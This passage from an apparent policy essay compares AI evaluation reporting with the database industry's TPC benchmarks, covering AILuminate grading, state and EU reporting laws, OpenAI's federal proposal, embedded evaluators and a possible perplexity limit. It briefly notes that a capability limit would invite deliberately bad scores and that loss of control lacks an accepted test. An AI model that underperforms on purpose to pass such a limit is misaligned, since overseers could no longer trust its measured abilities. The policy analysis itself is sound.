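Other vendors lost interest in the official tests. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks claims warehouse supremacy with benchmark test* (2021) reports that in November 2021 Databricks announced an audited TPC record 2.2 times as fast as the previous one. Databricks also compared itself with its rival Snowflake. In *Industry Benchmarks and Competing with Integrity*, Snowflake replied that the figures for its own product were neither audited nor reproducible, and that the main database companies had largely stopped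 publishing new results. Snowflake had an interest in saying so, but it was worth $107 billion at the time, so its lack of enthusiasm for benchmarks can't have deterred many investors. A voluntary council depends on customers distrusting vendors that don't publish results, as the theory of disclosure predicts they will.

### A common grade for chatbot safety

The nearest AI counterpart to the TPC is MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that has run speed tests for AI systems since 2018. In April 2024 it released a trial version of a safety benchmark, which later became AILuminate. Its leaders acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum that safety is harder to measure than speed because no single metric suits every use. For example, an adult who wants financial advice faces different risks from a child who wants help with a story.

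The benchmark began with one situation, an English speaker in Western Europe or North America using a general chatbot. The user could be malicious, vulnerable or neither. The prompts raised each type of hazard in several ways. For example, a user might say he is going to make a bomb, or ask how to make one, whether he should, or what excuse to give if he gets caught.

Human ratings can cost tens of dollars per response, and a full test might need tens of thousands of prompts. At $20 each, rating 20,000 responses would cost $400,000 per system. MLCommons therefore planned to have AI models do much of the rating, with people checking some of their ratings. This makes a large common test affordable, but the scores depend on the biases of the AI judges.

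The first full version of AILuminate came out in December 2024 and grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". The middle grades are relative to a reference system built from open-weight models. A system is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, systems that fail on 1.1% and 2.9% are both "Good", although the second fails more than 2.5 times as often. A buyer comparing two systems with the same grade therefore needs the underlying rates. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference system, a product could get a lower grade without having changed.

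Like the TPC, AILuminate gives companies shared tasks and a shared way of scoring them. But a good grade for refusing harmful requests in a chat is not evidence of how an agent behaves during a long task or how much a model could help an expert attacker. No council like the TPC exists for the tests that matter most for capability thresholds.

### What the laws ask developers to publish

Governments have started to require reports on the most capable models, but none of the four main sets of rules chooses a metric:

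| Rules | Format of the report | Method of testing | Metric | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required contents | General standards, no named tests | None | The EU's AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Broad headings | Developer's choice | None | Attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broad headings | Developer's choice | None | A new state office |
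| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to the other two states, according to OpenAI | No common method | None | Annual audits from 2028 |

The EU Code specifies evaluation methods in the most detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose serious risks across society. They should test rigorously, try hard to elicit the model's abilities and normally involve independent evaluators. But two companies could satisfy the Code with different tests, harnesses and units, and the public may see only a summary of each report.

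SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A reader can therefore find out whether a company tested for biological risks, but might still be unable to compare its score with another company's. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

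SB 315's annual audits could make the reports more reliable, but wouldn't make the results comparable unless the auditors also required common tests. An auditor can confirm that two companies each followed their own procedures without learning which model is more dangerous.

Congress could make reports more uniform fairly quickly by adapting the reporting templates in SB 53 and the EU Code, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. STREAM already offers a more detailed format for chemical and biological tests. Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, also wants a rule to specify when companies report, where they file and who settles disputes about what they leave out.

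### OpenAI's federal blueprint

Khan was responding to a proposal that OpenAI published under the same title on 2 June 2026. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common parts of the three states' laws into a national law, which would replace state rules on the same risks. Developers would publish reports on their evaluations and pay for annual independent audits. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

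Khan mainly objects that much of this depends on measurements that don't exist. Nobody has an agreed way to measure the loss of human control over AI, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. For the second, Anthropic and OpenAI give figures that are based on counting different things. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the missing methods together with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants the methods published and independently validated, with CAISI making the final decisions. Otherwise the companies could influence what counts as dangerous.

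The order of events matters too, because Congress could cancel the state laws in a single vote, while developing the tests and training the auditors would take years. If it cancelled the laws first, there could be a period with no working rules at either level. OpenAI's text offers some protection, since it proposes replacing state laws once the federal framework is in place and requiring evaluations only when CAISI has enough staff and expertise. Khan worries that lawmakers in a hurry might not wait.

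Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of certified private auditors for about five leading developers. Government evaluators could test all of them. That would also improve comparability, because one team could run the same tests on every model. The team would need enough money and specialists to keep up, and a draft House bill implies a budget of only about $100 million a year for CAISI.

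Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release if a model failed its tests. That would make a common metric more urgent, because companies that can tolerate poorly designed advisory tests will reasonably demand fair ones if the results can keep their products off the market.

### The September accord and embedded evaluators

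On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia met President Trump and signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR reports that they also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with companies or what goes into their reports.

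Anthropic had already announced the first embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. It chose the consulting firm Accenture, a business partner that promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A critical report could damage that partner, though Accenture may still do honest work.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed an open letter about such arrangements on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

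- Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and should control what they write.
- Each company should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies shouldn't be able to punish them for unwelcome findings, and their funding should be secure.
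- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Accenture's arrangement appears to fail the first condition if its other work for Anthropic is significant. METR is in a better position but still has ties to the industry. It said in one report that its free use of companies' products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff. In a field of a few dozen organisations, it would be hard to find experts with no such connections. Many of the letter's signatories also work for evaluators, which would gain work if every company had to embed several evaluators.

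Using independent testers wouldn't be enough to make results comparable, because differences between testers would remain if each company chose a different firm. The companies could reduce these differences by letting the same two organisations run a small set of common tests at each company, while other embedded staff investigated whatever seemed most worrying there.

Companies also need a reason to act on what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) analysed 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no public response from the company that was specific, was proportionate and credited the finding.

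The companies may have fixed some of the 154 without announcing it or naming the evaluator who found the problem, but outsiders can't check fixes they don't know about. The TPC, by contrast, marks a withdrawn result on its public list and gives the type of withdrawal. A similar public record for AI evaluations could list each finding, the company's reply and the result of a retest.

### A common limit on perplexity

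In November, Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity, a more ambitious use of the measure than reporting. A workable limit would need most of the TPC's rules and procedures. All the companies would have to use the same text and the same unit, such as bits per byte. Somebody other than the developers would have to run the test, keep the text secret and replace it from time to time in case it leaked into training data.

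The limit would need adjusting each time the text was replaced. Suppose the limit is 0.300 bits per byte, and an older model scores 0.330 on the old text and 0.340 on the new one. If the new text raises every model's score by the same proportion, the equivalent limit is 0.300 × 0.340/0.330, or about 0.309. But the new text might be much harder for one model than for another, so the testers would need to run several models on both texts.

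Companies would also treat a limit differently from a sales benchmark. The TPC wrote its rules assuming that every company wants a better score, so its auditors look for ways of inflating one. With a limit, the auditors would have to look for deliberately bad scores instead.

### Fixing a metric too early

Companies learn to do well on whatever measure counts. TPC-D is a good example, and so is Oracle's option if the Standish Group was right. The rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores suggests that AI developers can respond faster than database vendors could. If a law had made that benchmark the official measure of coding ability, companies might have had to keep reporting scores even after OpenAI found broken tasks in it.

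The TPC's history suggests some partial remedies. The TPC replaces benchmarks, and when a new version is not comparable with the old one, it moves the old results to a historical list. Its members vote on such changes, which is quicker than passing a law. It also requires vendors to test products that customers can buy now or soon. A similar rule would have disqualified Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 from Chatbot Arena.

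For dangerous capabilities, the rules would have to prevent companies from putting too little effort into testing. A regulator could set a minimum testing budget and require developers to keep doubling it until the score stops rising or reaches a fixed maximum. The numbers would soon be out of date, so an agency should set them rather than a statute.

Researchers don't yet have an accepted test for loss of control, so a single official metric for it would be premature. That objection applies much less to a standard report, because a developer can state its budget, number of attempts and grading rule even if everyone disagrees about which test is best. Regulators could standardise how developers report these facts now and add metrics as particular tests prove reliable.

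### Trade secrets and dangerous details

OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thinks these categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, and the annual audits wouldn't check whether the redactions were justified. She suggests that companies give a regulator a confidential, unredacted version to compare with the public one.

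The TPC's distinction between tuning and product is also useful here, because an AI developer could publish the harness, prompts and budget without revealing its training methods or the model itself. Publishing the harness would do more harm to a company that mainly sells its harness, for example as a coding tool, so a rule might reasonably let such a company disclose it only to an evaluator.

Some details would help attackers, such as the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge or the prompts that got past a model's safeguards. A report can leave those out and still give the number of questions, the grading method and how many attempts the testers made. Occasionally the scores themselves may help attackers. For example, a would-be poisoner could choose a model from a public ranking of how well each one helps with nerve agents. In that case, it would be safer to publish whether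 each model is above or below a common threshold and give the exact scores only to governments.

### Competition and securities law

Competitors who meet to agree on rules risk breaking antitrust law. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can share information about threats, evaluation methods and incidents. Khan calls this a request for a safe harbour, meaning protection from antitrust claims. Companies already have such protection when they share facts about cyberattacks, but she warns that evaluation methods and release practices are more sensitive. Companies could use the same meetings to coordinate their releases or set thresholds that keep newcomers out.

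The risk under competition law depends on what the companies agree on. TPC members agree on how to measure speed and then compete to be fastest. If rivals agreed on a common limit for base models, they would be agreeing on how good their products may become, which looks much more like the restrictions competition law exists to prevent. A government could avoid part of this problem by setting the limit itself after a public consultation.

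Securities law is a smaller obstacle, and it mostly affects when companies can publish. Zvi's suggestion about Anthropic's quiet period, for instance, would explain a delay of a few weeks but not a permanent refusal. Fixed reporting dates would give investors less reason to suspect that a company had released a figure to promote its shares. A regulator could collect all companies' figures confidentially and publish them on the same day, so that no investor saw them early. Listed companies already publish their accounts on a regular schedule, including after a bad quarter.
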